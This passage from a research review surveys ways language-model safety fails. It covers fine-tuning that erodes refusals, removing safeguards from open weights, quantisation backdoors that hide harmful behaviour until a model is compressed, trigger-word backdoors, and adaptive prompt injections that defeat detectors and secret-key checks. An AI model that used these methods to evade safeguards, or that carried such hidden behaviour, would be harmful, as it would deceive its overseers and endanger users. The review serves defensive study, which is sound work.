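Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a popular dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of replies scoring 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% on Llama 2. The team suggested that fine-tuning had eroded the models' earlier safety training, or that training them to be helpful had made them less likely to refuse. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more.

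How much fine-tuning weakens safety also depends on the task. In *Multitask Mayhem*, Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless examples of a single task (summarisation, coding, translation or classification). They gave the models 205 harmful prompts spread across writing, coding, translation and classification. Fine-tuning on code weakened safety the most. After it, GPT-4o-mini answered 48% of the harmful coding requests, up from 12%. Gemini's rate rose from 8% to 16%, and Llama's from 39% to 90%.

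The two commercial models still answered no harmful writing requests, and Llama answered 4%. A company that retested its coding assistant only with such requests would have found almost nothing wrong. Some combinations also became safer. Gemini, for example, stopped answering harmful coding requests after training on translation. Each task had only about 50 prompts, so small changes in either direction mean little, and the providers have since replaced these models.

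In *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), Pandey, Simko and colleagues tried to find out which features of a fine-tuning dataset make a model easier to jailbreak. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets and attacked each version with three automated jailbreak methods, including the GCG suffix search. The average attack success rate was 18.8% on the original model. It rose to between 20.0% and 21.7% after training on general, engineering, legal or cybersecurity data, and to 42.5% and 61.7% after training on two harmful datasets. Scores on tests of general ability hardly changed.

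The increases from harmless data are very small. The published rates are all consistent with a test set of 80 prompts. If that was its size, the largest increase under any one attack, five points, is only four prompts. The team measured features such as length, toxicity and variety of vocabulary, but six datasets are too few to separate the effects of these features. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that safety scores can vary surprisingly after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up, so a difference of four prompts could easily be noise. The much larger increases that Qi's and Jan's teams measured are harder to dismiss as noise. These results suggest that fine-tuning on harmless data can do serious damage but often doesn't, and that nobody can yet predict from the data alone when it will.

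### The safety gap

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect its customers' data, filter the model's replies and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once someone has downloaded the weights, and can't take the weights back.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, propose testing such models both with and without their safeguards. They work at the research group FAR.AI, and they define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between the two versions. Ideally they would measure this with realistic dangerous requests and expert answers, but they knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They estimate it instead from two simpler measurements:

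$$E = a \times c, \qquad \text{gap} = E_{\text{safeguards removed}} - E_{\text{as released}}$$

The accuracy $a$ comes from multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical or computer attacks. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The compliance rate $c$ is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model complies with, so a model that always refuses scores zero, however much it knows.

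The team removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3 models by fine-tuning them on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The table gives the results for biology, with $E$ calculated from the published accuracy and compliance figures.

| Model | Complies as released (%) | Complies after removal (%) | $E$ as released | $E$ after removal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
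| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 70 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 73 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18 | 78 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 80 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

After the safeguards are removed, the score rises with every increase in model size, because larger models answer more accurately and comply with more requests. The gap between the scores before and after removal narrows at 70B only because that model already complied with 18% of the requests as released. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, so the original safety training had suppressed the knowledge without erasing it.

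A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safe, and it is hard to interpret without the two scores behind it. As released, Alibaba's smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, complied with 74% of the biology requests. Fine-tuning on harmful examples lowered both its compliance rate and its accuracy, so its gap was about −0.15.

Fine-tuning also made the models worse at answering harmless trivia questions, although the decline was smaller in larger models. Refusal ablation avoided most of this decline. It edits the weights, without any training, to cancel an internal direction associated with refusing. After this edit, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 98% of the biology requests and answered trivia almost as well as before. The team couldn't get the method to work on the 405B model.

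The estimate is rough. Guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, so a fully compliant model that knew nothing would still score about 0.25. A model may also be worse at real dangerous tasks than at the harmless questions, which would make the estimate too high. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues note in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025) that their small datasets may not bring out everything a model can do, which would make it too low. Testing only the released version would be a more serious problem, because it would make the 405B model look about as safe as the 1B model. In 2025 Dombrowski's team found nothing in the public disclosures of Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek to suggest that these companies tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

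### What rounding can change

Compressing a model by quantisation can change its behaviour without any new training data. A 4-bit copy limits each weight to 16 values and takes up about a quarter of the original's space. Models on phones and laptops are usually copies of this kind, often made by third parties.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, describe how the simplest methods work. The software divides the weights into blocks and finds the largest absolute value in each block, $s$. It then replaces every weight $w_i$ in the block with the nearest allowed level:

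$$\hat{w}_i = s\,\alpha_j, \qquad s = \max_{w \in W} |w|$$

where $W$ is the block and $\alpha_j$ comes from a fixed list of numbers between −1 and 1. Suppose that the list is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and that the largest weight in a block is 0.8. The allowed levels are then −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, so a weight of 0.19 becomes 0, while a weight of 0.21 becomes 0.4.

A toy model might refuse harmful requests whenever two of its weights add up to more than 0.3. If both weights are 0.19, they add up to 0.38 and the model refuses. After rounding, both are 0 and the model complies. Testing the unrounded model wouldn't reveal this, however many prompts the testers tried.

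Real models have billions of weights, and many of the rounding errors cancel out, which helps compressed models stay useful. These errors may not cancel out for refusals. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 45 compressed builds of six models with higher-precision baselines. In nine builds, the quality of ordinary answers stayed within two points of the baseline or improved, while the refusal rate fell by between 12 and 68 points. Seven of the nine were made with AWQ or GPTQ, two widely used methods, at 4 bits per weight. A third format of about the same size, Q4_K_M, never changed the refusal rate by more than three points, as measured by the judge model.

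Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, investigated the reason for such differences, using three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. The 4-bit version of Qwen 2.5 3B was less safe than the original when Kaya supplied a compliant opening, going on to produce harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. The third model showed no significant change.

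Kaya tested whether the size of the rounding error was responsible by adding random errors of the same size to the weights of the two affected models. These had almost no effect on average. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the direction of the change in refusals. The effect on refusals therefore depends on exactly how the weights round, and neither the number of bits nor the model's general performance predicts it.

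Compression can also affect behaviours other than refusal. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that three models stored at 3-bit precision gave stereotyped answers to between 6% and 21% of the test items on which they had previously shown no bias.

### Attacks that wait for compression

In the toy model, any weight between −0.2 and 0.2 rounds to 0, so changing a weight within that range doesn't affect the compressed model. An attacker can use this to hide bad behaviour. The attacker starts with a model that behaves badly both before and after rounding, then retrains the full-precision model to behave well while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value. The published model behaves well when tested, but a user who compresses it gets the bad model back.

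Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that this works on language models. They altered StarCoder-3B, a coding model, so that 82.6% of the programs it wrote in testing were free of the security flaws they checked for, compared with 70.5% for the original. After 8-bit quantisation, this fell to 2.8%. The altered model also did slightly better than the original on two tests of general coding ability, so a user comparing scores would have reason to prefer it.

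That attack needed the exact range for every weight. GGUF, a popular file format for running models on personal computers, includes methods that fit the scale to all the weights in a block together, so an attacker can't calculate the ranges exactly. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that estimating the ranges from the rounding errors was accurate enough. They made four safety-trained models that became easy to jailbreak only after compression. The table gives the jailbreak rates in percent.

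| Model | Original | Altered, full precision | Altered, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.0 | 4.3 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.3 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 10.7 | 14.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 6.0 | 8.0 | 93.7 |

The 4-bit format here was Q4_K_M, which had very little effect on refusals in Kadadekar's tests and no significant effect on either model Kaya tried it on. Attackers can still exploit a format that rarely does damage by accident.

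One countermeasure is to add a little random noise to the weights before rounding, which pushes some of them out of the ranges the attacker chose. In the 2024 experiments, the right amount raised the share of an altered 8-bit model's code that was secure from 18.5% to 97.5%. Ten times as much noise ruined the model's ability to code. The 2025 experiments found that the best amount differed by a factor of ten between two models, so a user would have to tune the amount for each model.

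### Screening data and mixing in refusals

A company that offers fine-tuning can check the training data first. Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools on the 100 harmful examples from their strongest attack. The tools flagged between 4% and 17% of the requests and between 17% and 27% of the answers. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100, which means that much better screening was possible in 2023. But neither GPT-4 nor the other tools flagged any of the ten obedient-persona examples. Screening for harmful content also can't prevent the damage that comes from harmless data.

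The company can instead add its own examples of refusals to the customer's data, so that training also reinforces refusal. When Qi's team mixed 100 of these with the 100 harmful examples, 23.0% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies scored 5, compared with 91.8% without them. For the harmless Alpaca data, adding 250 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did not lower it further. Even with these examples, the model was still several times more likely to give a harmful reply than before fine-tuning.

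The safety examples also have to cover the right tasks. Jan and colleagues found that an existing set of written requests and refusals usually failed to protect models against harmful translation and classification requests. They built a set covering all four tasks in their study, and it lowered attack success across a range of tasks without making the models less helpful overall.

Dombrowski's team found a result that is harder to reconcile with the idea that refusals in the data protect a model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50 examples that contained only safe replies, many of them explicit refusals, and its compliance with dangerous biology requests rose from 0% to 74%. With 1,000 such examples, it reached 86%. Their learning rate was more than ten times the one Qi's team used for harmless data on Llama 2, though the two teams trained different sets of weights. Perhaps training at such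 a high learning rate does more harm than the refusals can offset.

A provider can also repair the model after a customer has fine-tuned it. Gong and colleagues trained altered models so that the models' internal representations of harmful requests moved back towards those of the original. This was the most effective defence they tried for closed models, and it kept working through several rounds of attack and repair. Like mixing in refusals, it works only where the provider controls the training.

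### Weights that resist tampering

For open-weight models, any protection has to be in the weights before release. Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model that stays safe even after someone fine-tunes it to be harmful. One approach is to simulate attacks during training. In outline, the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{A \sim \mathcal{A}}\big[\,\mathrm{harm}(A(\theta))\,\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{cost}(\theta)$$

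where $A(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack $A$, the set $\mathcal{A}$ contains the attacks the developer thought to simulate, and the last term penalises any loss of usefulness. As with RLHF's average over prompts, a real attacker can choose something outside the set.

The evidence so far on tamper-resistant safeguards is discouraging. Dombrowski and colleagues cite tests of two methods from 2024, TAR and RepNoise, that found both relatively brittle. Small changes to the attacker's training settings were enough to remove the safeguards. Gong's team tried a related approach, editing models or training them to unlearn harmful knowledge before an attack. This made the models less harmful before fine-tuning but didn't effectively protect them from it.

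Developers could also leave dangerous material out of pretraining, so that removing the safeguards would unlock less. Qi and colleagues thought this might limit the scope and severity of harmful behaviour, but warned that it would take a lot of resources and that a model might still work out harmful answers from the rest of what it had learned. Measuring the safety gap would be a natural way to test such a model. If the method works, the score should be low both before and after the safeguards are removed.

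### Testing again after every change

The most direct response is to test the version that people will use and to repeat the tests after each change. The quantisation results strongly support this. Kadadekar's nine dangerous builds would have passed an ordinary quality check, and the altered models in both of Egashira's papers would have passed a check at full precision.

A retest needs a careful comparison, however, because a few new failures don't show that a model has become less safe. In Kaya's experiments, the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of individual prompts even for 8-bit copies that behaved almost identically to the original overall. Kaya recommends running the original and the altered model on the same prompts, and using a copy with no expected change in behaviour to measure the noise.

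Full safety tests also take time, so Kadadekar proposes a quick first check that measures how much the opening phrases and length of a model's refusals have changed. The check flagged all nine dangerous builds and one borderline case for further testing, and cleared 23 of the 45 builds. But Kadadekar calibrated it on these same builds, and it would need recalibrating elsewhere.

Even a thorough retest can miss behavior that an attacker has hidden behind trigger words, because a tester who doesn't know the words is unlikely to find them by trying ordinary requests. Qi's team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that each contained a few trigger words, and on 100 refusals of harmful requests without them. On the team's usual 330 requests, only 4.2% of replies scored 5, close to the original model's 1.8%. When the trigger words were added, 63.3% did.

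For open-weight models, it also isn't clear who would test the compressed versions. According to Egashira and colleagues, users had shared more than 70,000 models compressed with GGUF's most popular family of methods by 2025. The 2024 paper reported that popular sharing platforms such as Hugging Face had no thorough testing of compressed models.

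## Twelve published defences tested against attackers who adapt

Researchers have proposed many ways to protect a model beyond its original safety training. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve of these defences with attacks adapted to each one. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

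### The case against fixed tests

Developers usually test a defence on a list of known attacks, or run a general-purpose search such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. Nasr's team argued that neither test shows much about how well the defence would work against an attacker who has studied it, so developers should judge a defence by attacks designed against it. Testing on known attacks is especially misleading if the developers built the defence with those attacks in mind.

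The team assumed, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence at all, regardless of how much computation it took. By their standard, a defence isn't secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. They also pointed out that no experiment of this kind can prove a defence robust, because a failed attack may have been weak.

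### How the attacks adapt

All the attacks repeat four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores how close each came to working against the defended system, selects the promising ones, and updates its approach.

In the search attack, a language model rewrites earlier attempts, eight at a time, after seeing how the defended system responded to them. A second model grades each attempt from 1 to 10. Most early attempts fail, so a plain yes or no would give the attacker nothing to improve on until it first succeeded. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario.

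The reinforcement learning attack trained the attacker model. For each task, the attacker ran 32 sessions of five attempts and received the system's output and a score after each one. Training then adjusted its weights to favour attempts that had scored well. The team also used GCG, a gradient-based attack, against one defence, though they found gradient methods unreliable on text, and recruited people to write attacks by hand.

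An attacker that optimises a score may find a way to raise it without breaking the defence. Against one defence, the attacker learned to do this by repeating a phrase many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. The team therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### Prompts, detectors and secret checks

The simplest defences add text to the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr's team tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as email) encounters hidden instructions while doing office tasks. The benchmark's own fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. A third method, RPO, adds text optimised to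 block known jailbreaks. The reinforcement learning attack got past it 98% of the time on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

The team also tested four detectors, which block text that looks like an attack. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Model Armor, is a Google product.

The last group of defences relies on a secret. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If both runs make the same tool call, such as sending an email, the instruction for that call probably came from the untrusted material. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of an injection.

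The table gives results on AgentDojo for the defences that work with any model. The attack columns show the percentage of scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 | 47 |
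| Prompt sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 | 75 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 | 49 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 | 56 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 | 71 |

The 1% rate for Spotlighting came from a model already trained against injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack got past Spotlighting 28% of the time, hardly less often than with no defence. GPT-5 Mini better illustrates how a static test can mislead. The static attack never worked on it, with or without a defence, but the search broke the undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

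PIGuard resisted best, at 71% on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Some of its resistance may therefore come from blocking harmless material. Many successful injections read like routine office notes, and often presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to take before helping the user. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block many genuine notes.

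The secret checks failed once the attacks took account of them. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about how the defence worked. When the team gave the attacker a full description, it found injections that acted only during the real run, and success rose to 95%. Against Data Sentinel, the attack got past the detector every time by redefining the terms of the assigned task, so that the model did the attacker's task while the detector still repeated its key.

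### People against automated search

Nasr's team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Although nobody told them which scenarios had a defence, they produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

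On 29 scenarios attempted by both people and the automated search, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could attempt a scenario on which the search was run only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search.

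Few individual attempts worked, however. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with Spotlighting. This doesn't show that Spotlighting made the model weaker, because each comparison used a single pair of tasks and participants chose where to spend their effort.

A larger competition had a similar result on newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 leading models. Participants succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

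### Training on a fixed set of attacks

Three of the twelve defences change the model's weights. *StruQ* (2024) puts the user's prompt and the untrusted data into separate fields and trains the model to follow instructions only in the first. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues build on this separation in *Meta-SecAlign* (2025). They took ordinary requests with accompanying data and inserted an instruction from another example into the data. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer a reply that answers the user over one that follows the inserted instruction. In 90% of the training examples, the inserted instruction simply stood at the start or end of the data, and in the rest it followed a fake reply.

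On AgentDojo's static attacks, this training cut the success rate on Llama 3.3 70B from 14.7% to 1.9%. Nasr's adaptive search raised it to 96%. The search did need more queries against the trained model, with a median of 37 in the scenarios it broke, compared with 14 on the original Llama. The reinforcement learning attack on StruQ made the model print a phrase of the attacker's choice in every case the team tried.

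Such failures occur partly because a model can learn a shortcut from the attacks it is trained on. Meta-SecAlign's predecessor, *SecAlign* (2024), always put the injected instruction at the end of the data. Chen and colleagues found that this kind of training taught a large model to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's own request, so the model sometimes returned nothing. Varying the position of the injections raised the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks it completed from 15.5% to 84.5%. This corrected the shortcut, but a model trained on a fixed set of simple attacks can still learn others.

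Research on image classifiers had already run into this problem. Those models misread pictures after tiny, carefully chosen changes, and training on a fixed collection of altered pictures protected them only until someone computed new ones. Training worked better when it searched for the most damaging change to each picture at every step, using the model as it then stood. The two kinds of training solve different problems:

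$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(\theta; x, a_0(x))\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a \in A} L(\theta; x, a)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss on example $x$ under an attack, $a_0(x)$ is an attack chosen before training began, and $A$ is the set of attacks that training searches. In the second problem, the attack changes whenever the weights $\theta$ change, so a shortcut that stops only the old attacks helps little. Nasr and colleagues note that even then, the protection covers only the kinds of attack in $A$.

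Their third example fits this explanation less well. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, deliberately avoided training on particular attacks. They worked on the model's internal representations (the numbers it computes while processing text), aiming to disrupt those that lead to harmful output whatever prompt had produced them. For harmful text, training minimised

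$$\max\big(0,\; \cos(r_{\text{original}}, r_{\text{new}})\big)$$

where $r_{\text{original}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ are the representations before and after training. The loss reaches zero once the two point in unrelated directions. A second loss kept representations of harmless text close to the originals. On Llama 3 8B, the average success rate across ten test conditions fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and that of prefilling from 84.9% to 3.3%, with almost no loss of ability.

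Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) warned that the claims might be too strong for attacks that directly alter the model's numerical inputs. Nasr's reinforcement learning attack needed only text and succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests. Circuit Breakers trained on a fixed set of harmful outputs, and Zou's team had found that it protected best against harms similar to those examples. This may partly explain why it failed, but Nasr's experiment tested only whether the defence would break.

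### What the retest leaves open

The attackers had advantages that real ones often lack. The search had a generous budget and access to each detector's confidence score, which showed when a rewrite looked less suspicious even if the detector still blocked it. These advantages don't fully explain the attacks' success, because participants in the competition also beat the detectors, and when the search succeeded on AgentDojo, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence.

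Nasr's team mostly tested the defences one at a time, whereas a company can use several together. They came closest to testing a layered system when they added outside defences to Meta-SecAlign. The search succeeded in 96% of scenarios against Meta-SecAlign alone, 84% when MELON was added and 64% when PIGuard was added. Layering seems to help, but the search still succeeded in most scenarios against two defences.

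The twelve results also can't be used to rank the defences, because success meant a harmful answer for Circuit Breakers, a printed phrase for StruQ and a completed tool call on AgentDojo. The team also chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. The AgentDojo attacks covered 80 scenarios from three of its four settings.

The twelve defences did not include systems such as CaMeL, a promising group in which an agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so an injection can't change the plan. The attack would have been certain to fail against these systems in most of the chosen scenarios, but they suit only some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposed a way to test these systems against strong adaptive attacks and described the outcome as unknown.

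Some evidence suggests that ordinary software can stop attacks that models cannot. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only program code that checked each reply before the user saw it held up, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, keeping a known secret out of a reply is a much narrower task than recognising any harmful action.

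Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a useful but limited part of a larger defence, because detectors are easy to add and can stop unsophisticated attackers.

### Retests in 2026

Other teams have since confirmed the weakness with different attacks. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker on 100 examples and ran it against the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign on 13 benchmarks. The attacker succeeded on 87% of single attempts on average, and almost every time when given ten attempts per case. They also tested seven other defences, including prompt sandwiching, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Data Sentinel, and found none that both resisted the attack and left the model useful.

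The same experiments show that a weak attack can easily make a defence look stronger than it is. Standard reinforcement learning averaged only a 5% success rate per attempt against Meta-SecAlign. Nearly all its early attempts failed, so it settled on the few that had worked and stopped exploring. PISmith pushes the attacker to keep varying its attempts and gives extra weight to rare successes. Even PISmith can stall, however. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a newer defence, ran PISmith against most of its test set-ups, and the attack's score never rose above zero. The paper cautions that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

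The difference between static and adaptive results isn't always as large as Nasr found. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best static and best adaptive attack on each of several defences for a small Qwen model. The average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. Attackers may also become stronger without much human effort. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised attack algorithms that, with access to the model's weights, succeeded every time against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign. The best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time.

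Meta-SecAlign's developers now say in their paper that it remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks. Some of them have worked on successors that make it clearer what went wrong. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) applied Meta-SecAlign's training to a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, and PISmith broke it in 94.0% of cases. Their own method reduced this to 9.0%. Under their method, the model being trained replies to an input containing an injection, and a copy of the original model, shown the same input without the injection, scores each token of the reply. Words that carry out the injected instruction score badly even if the rest of the reply is fine.

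SecOPD's training injections were nearly as simple as Meta-SecAlign's, and its developers did not optimise them against the model. Its result therefore complicates the lesson from image classifiers. A better training signal seems able to improve robustness a lot even when the training attacks are fixed, at least against PISmith on general instruction-following tasks.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, changed both the signal and the attacks. They argued that direct preference optimisation had held Meta-SecAlign back because it penalises a model for moving away from the original, and the original obeys injections. Their version compares the new model with a better target:

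$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{injected}}) = \pi_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

An ideal model would respond to an input with an injection exactly as the original model responds to the same input without one. The team also generated attacks during training, making up to 240 attempts per example to find a strong one. Training on stronger attacks cut the success rates of three adaptive attacks by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and the new objective cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

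They then ran Nasr's search attack on AgentDojo, with 800 attempts per task. The attack succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against the new model, compared with 78.8% against the same Qwen model trained with Meta-SecAlign's method. The new model did about as well as the undefended one on nine tests of ordinary ability. This is the best evidence so far that generating attacks inside the training loop works as a defence against prompt injection. The weights of the model generating those attacks stayed fixed, whereas co-training would update them too.

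SecPO's developers ran these tests themselves, and an outside team may find an attack they missed. That happened repeatedly with image classifiers. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences whose developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

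## Training an attacker model and a defender model together

In co-training, an attacker model learns which rewordings still get past the current defender, and the defender learns to resist them. Several teams have built such systems since 2024. Their defenders resist most fixed jailbreaks far better than the original models did, but training against an attacker that keeps adapting seems to be only part of the reason.

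### Replacing a search with a model

Adversarial training of image classifiers worked best when it searched for the most damaging input at every step. Nobody can search every prompt that asks for the same thing, because there are too many ways to word a request. Co-training replaces the search with an attacker model $\rho$, which reads a request $s$ from the training set $D$ and writes a prompt $x$:

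$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\; x \sim \rho(\cdot \mid s),\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, c(x,y) \,\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the defender, $y$ is its reply and $c$ is the cost of that reply, which is high if the reply is harmful or useless. The attacker maximises this cost and the defender minimises it. This makes the problem manageable, but the defender now practises only on what the attacker has learned to write. If the attacker never tries role play, the defender can finish training with a low average cost and still be easy to break with role play.

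In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024), Zheng, Guo and colleagues built an early version of this method, called GPO. They trained the defender for 200 steps against a frozen attacker, then the attacker for 400 steps against a frozen defender, and repeated the cycle. A classifier scored how safe each reply was. The attacker could also receive a bonus for prompts unlike those it had already written.

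Without the bonus, co-training was only slightly better than ordinary RLHF. On 2,000 of Anthropic's red-teaming prompts, the attack success rate was 10.9% after RLHF, 9.3% after GPO without the bonus, and 4.5% with it. Zheng and colleagues explained that an attacker trained without the bonus tended to write highly toxic prompts that all followed one pattern, so the defender learned little from them.

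### What each side gets rewarded for

GPO is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also used a game that is zero-sum at its core, but with a single model in both roles. In their system, Self-RedTeam, the model rewrites a request as the attacker and then answers the rewritten version as the defender. It reasons privately before writing in each role.

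In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that safety training is not a zero-sum game. Their system, AdvGame, uses separate attacker and defender models, whose different roles make the game asymmetric. They object to sharing weights between the two because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is already unsafe as a defender.

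This table uses invented scores to illustrate what can go wrong with the rewards. The first two columns of scores compare ways to reward a defender, and the last two compare ways to reward an attacker.

| Request and reply | Defender, judged on harm only | Defender, judged on harm and usefulness | Attacker, zero-sum (opposite of the previous column) | Attacker, AdvGame's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
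| Harmful request, safe reply | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Harmful request, harmful answer | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful request, nonsense | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Harmless request, helpful answer | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Harmless request, refusal | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless request, nonsense | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A defender scored only on avoiding harm can always get the top score by refusing every request. Scoring usefulness as well fixes this, as long as training includes harmless requests. But in a zero-sum setup, the attacker is then rewarded whenever the defender writes nonsense, which it may be able to cause just by sending a garbled prompt. This is much easier than getting a harmful answer, so the reward does little to encourage other attacks, and the defender gets little practice against persuasive requests.

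AdvGame rewards the attacker for making the defender confuse harmful and harmless requests. The attacker earns a reward when the defender complies with a harmful request, or when it refuses or deflects a harmless one. A nonsensical response from the defender earns the attacker nothing, because it is neither compliance nor a refusal or deflection.

Self-RedTeam partly avoids the nonsense problem in a different way. Its classifiers judge only whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. However, the reward doesn't measure the quality of answers, so nonsense in reply to a harmless request would count as a success for the defender. On the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, training on the game's rewards cut the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following, from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues raised it to 38.1%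 by mixing in examples of ordinary helpful answers, but this also raised the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 27.2% to 37.2%.

### How AdvGame trains both models

Each step of AdvGame starts with a plain request that is labelled harmful or harmless. The attacker writes two versions of it, and the defender writes two replies to each version. A judge model picks the better reply in each pair. For a harmful request, the better reply is the one that more skilfully steers the user towards safe information on a related subject. The judge then compares the two attacks using the defender's better reply to each. An attack that changes the meaning of the original request loses automatically to one that doesn't.

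Both models learn from these comparisons through direct preference optimisation. For the defender, the loss is

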